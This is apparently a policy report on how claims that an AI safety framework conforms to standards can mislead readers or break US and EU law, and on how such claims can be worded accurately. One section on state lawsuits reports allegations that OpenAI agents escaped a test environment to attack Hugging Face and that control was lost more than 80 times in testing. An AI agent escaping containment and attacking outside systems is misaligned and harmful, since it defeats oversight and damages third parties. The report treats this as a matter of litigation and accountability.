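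Telling consumers that the FDA has not evaluated a supplement doesn't seem to work very well. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarises a review of 11 studies, in which consumers either failed to notice the disclaimer or said that it didn't change their view of the product. When researchers randomly showed people products with or without the disclaimer, it hardly affected how people perceived the products. Many still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it had not. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users agreed that a government agency must approve the effectiveness of weight-loss and herbal products before anyone can sell them.

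That last result concerns a belief about the law that people presumably held before they saw any label. Someone who is sure that the government checks supplements may treat small print as a technicality. MM+M, a trade publication that covered the same review, reports that many consumers dismissed the disclaimer as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", but that FDA approval did increase people's perception of safety. If so, readers give weight to an approval but largely ignore a statement that there wasn't one.

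In one experiment that doesn't fit this pattern, information about FDA approval made no statistically significant difference to how safe or effective people thought an immune-system supplement was. The same researchers then taught some participants how the law regulates supplements, and those participants rated supplements as less safe and less effective than a control group did. As in the drug trials, explaining the rules seems to have worked better than a bare denial.

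Placement may account for some of the failure. Hua, Granger and colleagues (2021), in *A content analysis of marketing on the packages of dietary supplements*, looked at weight-loss and muscle-building products and never found the FDA disclaimer on the front of the package. Products with disclaimers and warnings also made more marketing claims on average, so a shopper would have seen plenty of promises before turning the package round. The SEC's statement, by contrast, has to appear on the front cover of a prospectus, and the supplement studies don't show how well a disclaimer would work there. (The FDA is thinking of letting supplement makers repeat the disclaimer less often, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA May Relax Dietary Supplement Warning Label Rules*.)

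A disclaimer may backfire. *Decoding DSHEA*, a trade article from Holistic Primary Care, says that in FDA research, many consumers took the disclaimer on supplement labels to mean that the FDA does evaluate supplements. This account is second-hand, but the misreading is plausible because the disclaimer puts the agency's name on the package.

Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, make the strongest case against disclaimers. They reviewed 18 experiments and concluded that government-mandated messages increased confusion in all of them. In the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions, they judged the messages ineffective or harmful. They also showed 317 people advertisements from two dentists who offered implants, only one of whom had credentials in implant dentistry. People who saw a disclaimer required by Florida were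 more likely to recommend the dentist without the credentials, and they drew false and damaging conclusions about the dentist who had them.

Green and Armstrong ran this experiment for a court case about the disclaimer, and they oppose mandatory disclaimers on principle, so there is reason for some caution about their verdict on the earlier studies. Their dentists also differ from the supplement makers, because the Florida disclaimer seems to have cast doubt on a real credential. They themselves cite a meta-analysis in which product warnings increased compliance by 15.7% on average, though in a third of the comparisons the warning had no effect or made behaviour less safe. They also note that bold capitals, which Illinois requires for its prospectus statement, are harder to read.

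### Vague claims that readers complete for themselves

A claim that never mentions an authority can also mislead readers. American supplement labels may say that a product "supports heart health", which legally describes a normal function of the body, not the prevention of disease. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, used two randomised surveys, with 4,403 US adults in total, to test whether people see the difference.

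In the first survey, everyone saw a label for fish oil. Among people whose label made no health claim, 53.9% thought the product was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 62.5% of those whose label said "supports heart health". A third group saw a claim about coronary heart disease in wording the FDA allows, with a note on the back that the research was not conclusive, and 60.3% of them expected the benefit. The vague claim was at least as persuasive as the explicit one that the FDA had reviewed.

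The second survey used a fictional supplement, "Viadin H". About 40% of the people who saw a label about the heart expected the supplement to prevent heart attacks, compared with about 20% of those who saw a label about the brain. Wording seems to matter most when people know little about the product, since the fish oil labels made no significant difference among people who already took fish oil.

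The surveys have limits. Participants were better educated than the general population and more likely to take supplements. Some probably clicked at random, since a fair number expected Viadin H to prevent cancer or osteoporosis whatever label they saw. The surveys also measured beliefs rather than purchases.

"Aligned with international standards" works much like "supports heart health". Both phrases claim a relationship to something good without promising a result, but a reader can easily infer one. Most people also know less about AI safety frameworks than about fish oil, so they would have few prior beliefs to keep them from making that inference.

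### Adverse selection and the TRUSTe seal

A reader who understands a seal correctly can still be wrong to trust it, because the companies that seek it may be worse than those that don't. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and it arises when a certificate is easy to get and most valuable to the companies that deserve it least.

Suppose there are 1,000 software companies, 900 careful and 100 careless. Most of the careful ones have good reputations, so only 10% of them apply for a certificate. The careless ones need the reassurance more, so 40% of them apply. The first column below shows what happens if the certifier accepts every applicant, and the second if it rejects nine out of ten careless applicants.

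| | Certifier accepts everyone | Certifier rejects 90% of careless applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies with a certificate | 90 | 90 |
| Careless companies with a certificate | 40 | 4 |
| Careless share of certified companies | 40 of 130 (31%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Careless share of uncertified companies | 60 of 870 (7%) | 96 of 906 (11%) |

Before looking for a certificate, a customer should think a company has a 10% chance of being careless. A certificate from the lenient certifier is a warning sign, because it should raise that estimate to 31%, while one from the strict certifier should lower it to 4%. In general, a certificate is evidence that a company is careful only if careful companies are more likely than careless ones to hold it.

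Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this effect among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically, gave each form a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on test computers to look for spyware. By this measure, certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, with 50 of 924 failing (5.4%) compared with 13,148 of 528,457 uncertified sites (2.5%).

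Certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads and sign-up forms, which might have both more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and more reason to want a seal. The result also held when he controlled for a site's popularity and whether it had a commercial address.

TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites said about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required any member to change anything. Some years later, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against TRUSTe over how it represented its programme.

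The membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had to assume that the sites SiteAdvisor found untrustworthy had always been so. This decline could explain why a nearly worthless seal survives. Respectable early members give the seal a good reputation, and later members can benefit from it until customers learn better.

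TRUSTe objected to the use of SiteAdvisor as the measure, arguing that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its customer list by mistake and had never been certified. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe's first objection has some force, because its rules set no limit on how many emails a site could send. A site could bombard people with junk mail and still deserve its privacy seal. But this helps TRUSTe less than it might seem to, because customers who saw the word "trust" probably weren't thinking only of privacy policies. Edelman assumes this but did not survey any customers, so his study is evidence about who gets a seal, not about how people read it. Hundreds of companies kept paying for the seal, which is indirect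 evidence that people valued it.

Edelman also examined a stricter privacy seal, BBBOnLine, which required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. That is a lower rate than among uncertified sites, but the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates by then, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed to new ones.

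This does not show that AI developers with certificates are worse than those without. Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and scored highest when Stelling and colleagues reviewed safety frameworks. There are so few frontier developers that a reader can look at each one instead of relying on averages. Adverse selection is a more plausible worry among the thousands of smaller companies that sell AI products, especially where an unaccredited certifier will certify any company that pays.

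### Labels and claims for AI products

Early research on AI labels mainly examined whether people want them. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues combined interviews with a survey of ordinary users and found that a label made people more willing to trust and use an AI system, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance. Greater trust is good only if it is warranted, and people's willingness to use a labelled system doesn't show what they think somebody has checked.

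Researchers have since studied the people who build AI systems. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) recruited interviewees through mailing lists and social media and particularly invited developers. People with no understanding of AI could also take part, but none applied. Five participants had worked with at least one of the study's researchers. Such a sample can show what practitioners think of a label, but not whether the public would mistake it for official approval.

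There is more evidence about what companies claim. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared the marketing of 119 medical devices with the public summaries of their FDA clearances, which dated from November 2021 to March 2022. The two were consistent for 96 devices (81%). Another 15 (13%) were "discrepant", meaning that their marketing mentioned AI or used related terms, but the summary did not mention AI capabilities and the device was not on the FDA's list of AI devices. The remaining 8 were "contentious" because their marketing only hinted at AI, with words like "smart".

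One discrepant device was an ultrasound system for measuring blood flow in the brain. Its advertisement referred to "cutting-edge AI", but its clearance summary referred only to an algorithm. The FDA may still have known about the AI, since a summary can leave things out. Clark and colleagues had trouble obtaining some of the marketing material, and they do not claim that any of the devices were unsafe. But a doctor who saw the advertisement and knew that the device had FDA clearance might well assume that the FDA had assessed the AI.

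The number of such devices has grown since then. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reviews every AI-enabled device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, and finds that three had been tested on patient outcomes. A patient who thinks FDA clearance means doctors have shown that an AI device improves people's health would almost always be wrong.

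### Would journalists, investors and officials do better?

None of the studies above tested a claim about an AI safety framework. Most asked consumers to judge a product, often in a few minutes and with nothing at stake. A framework's readers are more likely to be journalists, business customers, investors and officials, who have more time and can ask to see a certificate. A large customer can have its security team read the scope statement, and a regulator's officials should at least know what the regulator has approved.

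Expertise protects readers only partly, however. Some physicians share their patients' assumption that a newly approved drug is likely to help. Clark and colleagues, who are medical researchers, studied only cleared devices, yet they ask whether the devices were "appropriately approved" and write that clearance "implies endorsement of safety and effectiveness". The FDA forbids companies to give the impression that a cleared device is approved. If specialists writing about FDA clearance use these terms interchangeably, a technology reporter with an hour to write about an AI framework may do so too.

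Many people also learn of a claim second-hand. An investor, for example, may see only a journalist's headline about "certified AI". Second-hand accounts would probably omit any disclaimer in the original document. In the supplement studies, the disclaimer was on the package, so those studies could well overestimate how much a disclaimer protects a framework's eventual readers.

The hardest question is what people already assume about AI regulation. Americans know the FDA well, so they could easily assume that it checks supplements as well as drugs. No equally familiar agency approves AI models, and readers who know this may take a developer's claim as the company's own opinion. Others may think that something so widely described as dangerous must need a licence. These readers would probably see approval in almost any wording, and nobody can tell from studies of fish oil how many of them there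 are.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether readers take a conformity claim for official approval. They could show journalists and corporate buyers the same short announcement with different wording ("aligned with", "certified against" or "approved under") and ask them who had examined what. Drawing on the Schwartz and Woloshin trial, they could add a version with a sentence explaining that no authority approves safety frameworks, to see whether professional readers notice the explanation and include it in the summaries they write.

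## When does a conformity claim become unlawful?

American law on deception also depends on what readers understand. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled.

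If reasonable readers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. The FTC also considers the claim's audience. A hospital's security team might correctly understand "certified against ISO/IEC 42001" in a sales document, while ordinary users who saw the same words in a chatbot app might think the chatbot itself was certified. The claim could then be lawful in the sales document but deceptive in the app.

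The FTC also holds that a company making a factual claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. So a company that announces "Our AI safety framework meets international standards" without first checking the framework against those standards can break the law, even if the framework later turns out to meet them.

A literally true claim can fail the test too. In 1942, Reader's Digest published laboratory tests of leading cigarette brands and told readers that the differences in tar and nicotine were too small to matter. Old Gold had the lowest figures, and its maker, P. Lorillard, advertised this but left out the magazine's conclusion. In 1950, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against the advertisements, although the ranking was accurate. A developer would be doing much the same if it advertised an outside review of its risk report but left out the reviewer's finding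 that the argument was inadequate.

### FTC guidance on certificates and endorsements

The FTC's most detailed guidance on certificates is in its Green Guides, which cover only environmental claims. Under section 260.6 (eCFR, *Certifications and seals of approval*), it is deceptive to misrepresent, "directly or by implication", that an independent third party has endorsed or certified a product, package or service. According to JD Supra, the Green Guides are administrative interpretations and not independently enforceable, so the FTC would still have to prove a breach of section 5. They are still a good indication of how the FTC would reason about an AI certificate, because section 5 applies to both kinds of claim.

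The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2015) uses invented products to show when a seal is deceptive. In one example, a paint company puts a "GreenLogo" seal in its advertisement. This is deceptive if no independent certifier evaluated the paint, unless the company clearly states that it awarded the seal to itself and which limited benefits the seal refers to. In another, a certifier awards a "Certified Non-Toxic" seal. The seal falsely implies that the certifier is independent, because industry members can veto changes to the standards even though most board members come from outside the industry. In a third, a company prints an association's seal in a brochure for trade buyers because it is a member. This is deceptive because buyers are likely to think the association evaluated the product.

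AI companies could easily make each of these mistakes. Under the Green Guides, a company must also have evidence for every claim its certificate reasonably conveys, even if the certificate is genuine. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a developer whose ISO/IEC 42001 certificate led customers to think its models were safe would need evidence of the models' safety.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which apply to products of any kind, define an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the opinions, beliefs, findings or experiences of somebody other than the advertiser. Because the definition includes findings, a developer that quotes an evaluator's test results in its marketing may be using an endorsement. The developer may not reword the results in a way that distorts the evaluator's view, and may use them only while it has good reason to believe that the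 evaluator still holds that view. It must also disclose any connection with the evaluator, such as payment, that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement.

### TRUSTe and Privacy Shield

Edelman found TRUSTe's privacy seal on a disproportionate number of untrustworthy websites. TRUSTe told the public that it recertified its clients every year, but in November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe replied that the skipped checks were less than a tenth of those due. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

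TRUSTe settled without admitting the allegations. It paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent how or how often it evaluates clients. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the charge about the clients' descriptions because the wording was true when TRUSTe supplied it. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case doesn't establish that TRUSTe broke the law, but it shows that the FTC will pursue a certifier as well as the companies that display its seal. A client could truthfully have written "TRUSTe has certified our privacy practices" while its readers relied on an annual check that hadn't taken place.

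The Privacy Shield cases were simpler. Until the EU's highest court struck it down in July 2020, Privacy Shield let American companies receive personal data from the EU if they promised to follow its privacy principles. Companies certified themselves each year to the US Department of Commerce, which published a list of participants.

In September 2017, the FTC announced its first three Privacy Shield settlements, with Decusoft, Tru Communication and Md7. Each had claimed to take part in the programme but, according to the FTC, had started an application and never finished it. In 2018, the FTC brought a similar case against ReadyTech, a training company that said it was "in the process of certifying". The FTC alleged that this was false because ReadyTech had started an application in October 2016 but not completed the necessary steps. All four companies settled without paying a fine. Their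 orders forbid them to misrepresent whether they belong to, comply with, or are certified or endorsed by a privacy or security programme run by a government, self-regulator or standards organisation. They can face civil penalties if they break those orders.

In December 2019, the FTC formally found that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, had claimed to participate in Privacy Shield after its certification lapsed. The company was bankrupt and did not contest the case.

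These cases were easy to prove because anyone could compare the claim with the Commerce Department's list. The FTC did not need to judge how well a company protected data. There is no such list for checking a claim like "aligned with international standards", so a regulator would find it much harder to disprove.

### Four practices the EU bans outright

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers what businesses tell consumers. As with section 5, a factually correct statement can be misleading under it if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchasing decision. Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so the authority doesn't have to show how consumers would react. The first four concern codes, marks and claimed approvals.

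| Banned practice | An invented claim that would probably break the ban |
|---|---|
| Claiming to have signed a code of conduct when the trader has not | A developer that is still considering the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice tells subscribers that it is a signatory |
| Displaying a trust mark, quality mark or equivalent without the necessary authorisation | A developer leaves a certifier's mark on its sign-up page after the certifier has withdrawn the certificate |
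| Claiming that a public or other body has endorsed a code when it has not | A developer says that the EU's AI Office backs an industry group's code, though the office has never commented on it |
| Claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a trader or product when it has not, or without complying with the terms of the approval | A developer advertises its chatbot as "approved by the AI Office" |

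The last ban can apply even to a company with a genuine certificate, because it requires compliance with the certificate's terms. A developer that put a management system certifier's mark on a product would break its contract with the certifier, and could well commit a banned practice too. The ban also covers false claims of endorsement by private bodies, such as a false claim that METR had endorsed a model.

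The first ban covers only a false claim to have signed a code. A company that signed a code and then ignored it comes under a separate article of the directive, which is harder to enforce. That article applies only if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, the company has indicated that it is bound by the code, and the breach is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. Many promises in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice depend on judgement, so some might not count as firm and verifiable.

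Since 27 September 2026, an amendment has also banned sustainability labels that are backed by neither a certification scheme nor a public authority. The amendment defines these as labels about environmental or social characteristics, so a self-awarded "responsible AI" badge might count if it promoted the product's social characteristics. No court seems to have decided this yet.

### Business customers, governments and investors

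The directive applies only to practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying products to consumers. If a developer put "approved by the AI Office" on a page where people subscribe to its chatbot, the blacklist would apply. It probably wouldn't apply to the same words in a safety framework written for officials, or in a sales presentation to a bank.

A different EU law, the 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising, gives the bank some protection. It covers advertising that deceives the people it reaches and is likely to affect their economic behaviour or injure a competitor. It has no blacklist, so somebody would have to show that the claim was likely to deceive. It also covers only statements made to promote goods or services, and a developer could argue that its safety framework isn't such a statement. Some EU countries give businesses more protection than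 the directive requires.

American law distinguishes less sharply between claims made to consumers and claims made to businesses. The FTC applied section 5 of the FTC Act to Md7, which managed property leases for mobile phone networks, even though its customers were companies. The Green Guides expressly cover transactions between businesses.

The US government has a stronger remedy as a customer, because the False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly or recklessly make false claims for government money. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, had to follow a NIST standard for protecting sensitive information and report its own score, on a scale from -203 to 110. In January 2021 it reported 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was -142, but MORSECORP did not correct the score it had reported until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It admitted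 these facts and paid $4.6 million in a 2025 settlement. An AI developer that sold its models to the Pentagon and misreported its conformity with a contractual standard could face the same kind of case.

Securities laws protect investors from misleading conformity claims. The software company SolarWinds stated on its website that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide similar in kind to NIST's AI framework. The SEC sued in 2023, alleging that the company's internal assessments showed serious gaps. SolarWinds argued that following the framework meant using it to assess itself, not achieving any particular result. In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim about the website statement continue, mainly because of what the company had said about passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided what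 it means to "follow" a voluntary NIST framework. That leaves the many AI developers who make similar claims without a ruling to rely on.

### Certification marks and official seals

A certification mark, such as ENERGY STAR, is a kind of trade mark that its owner licenses to others to show that their products or services meet the owner's standards. Under American law, the owner must control how others use the mark, may not refuse it to someone who meets the standards, and may not sell the kind of goods or services that it certifies. EU law similarly bars the owner from supplying what it certifies. A developer therefore couldn't register "Certified Safe AI" as a certification mark and award it to its own models.

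Even someone with a valid certificate can infringe a mark. A security training company advertised an instructor as a "Master CISSP". He held the CISSP, an information security qualification, but the mark's owner awards no "Master" level and sued the company. A lower court ruled for the company. In 2016 an appeals court revived the suit because customers could be confused about whether the owner had endorsed the "Master" title. It did not decide whether the company had infringed the mark.

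Trade mark law has little effect on a company that uses no mark. "Certified" is an ordinary word, and a company can generally name a standard to refer to it. If the reference is false, the law on deception is the better remedy.

Stricter rules protect governments' names and seals. Since April 2024, an FTC rule has banned businesses from materially misrepresenting, even by implication, that a government body endorses or sponsors them. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation, whereas section 5 alone generally carries no penalty for a first deceptive claim. The rule also covers false claims of endorsement by another business or a non-profit.

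It is a crime to display certain federal seals, including the president's, in a way calculated to give a false impression of government approval. A company that signed the White House accord may say so, but would run a serious risk by printing the presidential seal on its safety framework. The Paris Convention on industrial property requires member countries to protect one another's state emblems and official inspection marks.

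### Inquiries and suits over AI safety claims

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violation.

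In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators may compare what the companies said with what they did. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, as Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported. By early November the FTC had announced no action against either company. The inquiry also includes METR, which both companies used to analyse incidents. Including METR is not an accusation, and after the TRUSTe case it isn't surprising that the FTC would question evaluators as well as developers.

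State attorneys general have gone further and sued OpenAI, mainly under state consumer protection laws, many of which resemble section 5. Their claims are so far only allegations.

| State | What the state alleges about OpenAI's statements | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June 2026 | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings | (See below for its replies to other states) |
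| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, 14 October 2026 | OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing | It has built protections for children and will keep improving them |
| Texas | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable without adequate guardrails | It works with experts to reduce risks, and standards should cover the whole industry |
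| California, 16 November 2026 | OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading | The suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified |

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI is the first led by a state, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The complaint opens with a picture of an OpenAI blog post claiming that the company works with experts to update its systems and reduce risks. Florida's response is "Not so," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

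The eight states filed separately on the same day. The allegation about testing, reported in Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), comes closest to this report's subject because "adequate" implies a standard for judging the tests. But the states don't appear to allege that OpenAI named one. They seek civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that the allegations alone do not establish liability. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* describes a similar suit under Texas's deceptive trade practices law.

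California's suit is the most relevant to safety frameworks. It follows the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be confined to a test environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

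The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, which has its own ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes. If the case reaches judgment, it could help settle when a gap between a developer's policies and its conduct makes its public assurances unlawful.

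As reported, none of these suits accuses OpenAI of claiming a false certificate, an official approval or conformity with an outside standard. Older and smaller AI cases do include such accusations. In January 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million to settle FTC allegations that it had falsely claimed its AI tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a technical standard for serving disabled users. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions.

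In March 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers over false claims about AI. Delphia, which paid $225,000, had said it used clients' data in its AI models when it did not. Global Predictions, which paid $175,000, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC found to be false. Neither company admitted or denied the findings. The Global Predictions case is small, but the company used the word "regulated" to promote an AI product.

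Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so the SEC may soon have larger claims to consider. A company is generally liable to investors for a material false statement in its registration statement, even if it made an honest mistake. A sentence about Anthropic's safety framework could therefore carry more legal risk in that document than on its website. The required statement that the SEC has not approved the shares would not protect Anthropic.

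### Does liability discourage disclosure?

A company that publishes nothing about its safety practices can't be sued for misdescribing them. Liability for false claims might therefore make developers say less, and the public would lose useful information.

In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its suppliers' factories with letters, press releases and advertisements, some of which publicised a favourable report by an outside firm it had hired. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued over these statements. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, so the law against false advertising could apply to them. The court didn't decide whether they were false. Nike settled for $1.5 million in 2003 without admitting fault. It also withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002, citing the ruling.

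One view is that the law punishes only claims that go beyond the evidence. A developer that truthfully reports comparing version 2 of its framework with a standard and finding three gaps runs little risk of deceiving anyone. SB 53 gives it further protection by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. American securities law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not those in a company's initial public offering.

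Precision can also add legal risk. A precise claim gives a plaintiff something to disprove, whereas courts often dismiss vague claims as "puffery" that no reasonable person would rely on. In 2019 an appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Cigna, a health insurer that had praised its own integrity and commitment to compliance before regulators sanctioned it for serious failures. The court thought the statements were too generic to mislead an investor. A cautious lawyer might well conclude that "We are committed to responsible AI" is safer than a list of three gaps, even though the list is far more useful.

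Compulsory disclosure answers the objection better, because it does not let developers stay silent. Large developers in California must publish a framework whether or not they fear a lawsuit. They can still write it vaguely, so the requirement helps only to the extent that it demands specific content.

The Nike case also suggests that the silence may not last. Nike resumed its reports in 2005 and for the first time published the names and addresses of more than 700 factories that made its products, so outsiders could go and look.

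## How should a claim about an AI safety framework be worded?

A developer that wants to disclose its safety practices without overstating them can start from ISO/IEC 17050, the international standard for suppliers' declarations of conformity. Part 1 covers the declaration, and Part 2 covers the records that support it. ISO/IEC confirmed Part 1 in October 2025 and Part 2 in February 2026, so the 2004 text of both is still current. According to ISO/IEC, a declaration is meant to give assurance that an identified object conforms to stated requirements and to make clear who is responsible for that conformity.

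### What the declaration has to state

Part 1 sets eight minimum contents. The right-hand column below adapts each to a safety framework.

| What ISO/IEC require | What a framework declaration should give |
|---|---|
| A unique identification of the declaration | A number that later corrections can refer to |
| The issuer's name and contact address | The legal entity responsible for the claim, not just a brand |
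| Identification of the object | The framework's title, version and date, and the models and companies it covers |
| The statement of conformity | One sentence saying what conforms to what |
| A complete and clear list of the requirements, with any options selected | The standard's number, title and edition, and the clauses that the framework meets |
| The date and place of issue | The same |
| The signature, name and function of an authorised person | An officer with authority over the framework |
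| Any limitation on validity | An end date, and the events that would end the declaration sooner |

This list does not include unmet requirements, presumably because suppliers normally declare only what conforms. A framework declaration should still name them, because a reader who sees 46 clause numbers may not notice that four are missing.

The object of the declaration needs the most thought. Under part 1, it can be a product, process, management system, person or body. A document isn't on that list, although ISO/IEC's newer vocabulary is broad enough to include one. The developer should therefore say whether it is declaring that the text of its framework contains what the standard requires, or that its staff do what the text describes. The second declaration needs much more evidence. ISO/IEC also provide that a declaration for a group of similar products covers each product in the group.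 By the same logic, a claim about "our models" would cover an unassessed model that only employees use.

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), which investment managers follow when they report past returns, are a good guide to which companies a claim should cover. CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020) requires a firm to define itself as it presents itself to clients, and forbids it to define itself narrowly just to make compliance easier. If two related firms share a brand and only one complies, the other must not benefit inappropriately from the claim. An AI company could easily create this problem by applying its framework only to its research company while a subsidiary sells older models under the same name.

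Developers also have to decide what vague requirements mean. In the key to its example framework, METR quotes the EU code's requirement for a "high-level description" of risk processes, then explains that it takes this to include how the developer will fulfil five of the code's other commitments, and why. This lets readers see the interpretation and disagree with it. A declaration should likewise state its interpretation of a requirement wherever a different one would change the result.

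### The records behind it

A declaration must rest on the results of an assessment, such as a test, audit or examination. Outsiders may carry it out, but ISO/IEC state that citing their results does not reduce the supplier's responsibility. ISO/IEC also recommend that different people review the results and sign the declaration. Both can still be the supplier's employees, so the supplier should name the reviewer's position in the declaration and say whether the reviewer helped to write the framework.

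According to the French edition of Part 2, ISO's *Évaluation de la conformité* (2004), the supporting file should include, where applicable, a description of the object, design documents, the assessment methods and the reasons for choosing them, the results, and an evaluation of those results that covers deviations and concessions. It should also identify the assessors and give their qualifications and any accreditation.

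The central record for a framework would be a table with a row for each clause, listing the passage that addresses it, the assessor's verdict and the reason. If the declaration covers conduct, the file also needs evidence such as evaluation reports, release decisions and any exceptions managers granted.

The supplier must show this file to the relevant regulator on request, as far as regulations require, but can choose whether to show it to anyone else. A developer could therefore follow both parts of the standard and publish only the declaration. It would do better to also publish the clause table, with redactions where a security measure has to stay secret. ISO/IEC suggest that people may accept a declaration more readily if the supplier keeps its records and makes them available.

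### Which verb fits which evidence

The following table orders common wordings by how much checking a reader can reasonably assume. S stands for a standard that contains requirements.

| Wording | Least evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "informed by S" | The drafters read S and can point to something they wrote because of it | Which parts of S they ignored |
| "designed to meet S" | The drafters worked from a list of S's requirements | Whether they succeeded |
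| "maps to S" | A table pairs passages of the framework with clauses of S | Whether each passage meets its clause |
| "aligned with S, except for the differences listed" | Somebody has compared the two documents and recorded the differences | Whether the matching parts fully conform |
| "we assess that it conforms to S" | Evidence for every applicable clause, followed by a review and a decision | Whether an outsider would agree |
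| "audited by A against S, with result R" | A's final report on the framework | Whatever A did not examine |
| "certified by C against S" | A certificate in force from an independent body, with the framework in its scope | Whether S is demanding enough |

A wording lower in the table doesn't always reflect better on the framework. Even an audit that found serious failures supports "audited by", so a claim that uses that phrase should also state the result. "Approved by" isn't in the table because only an authority's decision can support it, however much evidence the developer has.

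An "audited by" claim should also say what was audited. Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Statement of Position on Global Investment Performance Standards* (2020) describes two separate jobs for accountants: examining an investment firm's claim that it complies with GIPS, and examining particular funds and the reports on them. After either, the firm could say it had been "audited". Similarly, an auditor might examine an AI developer's whole framework or a single risk report.

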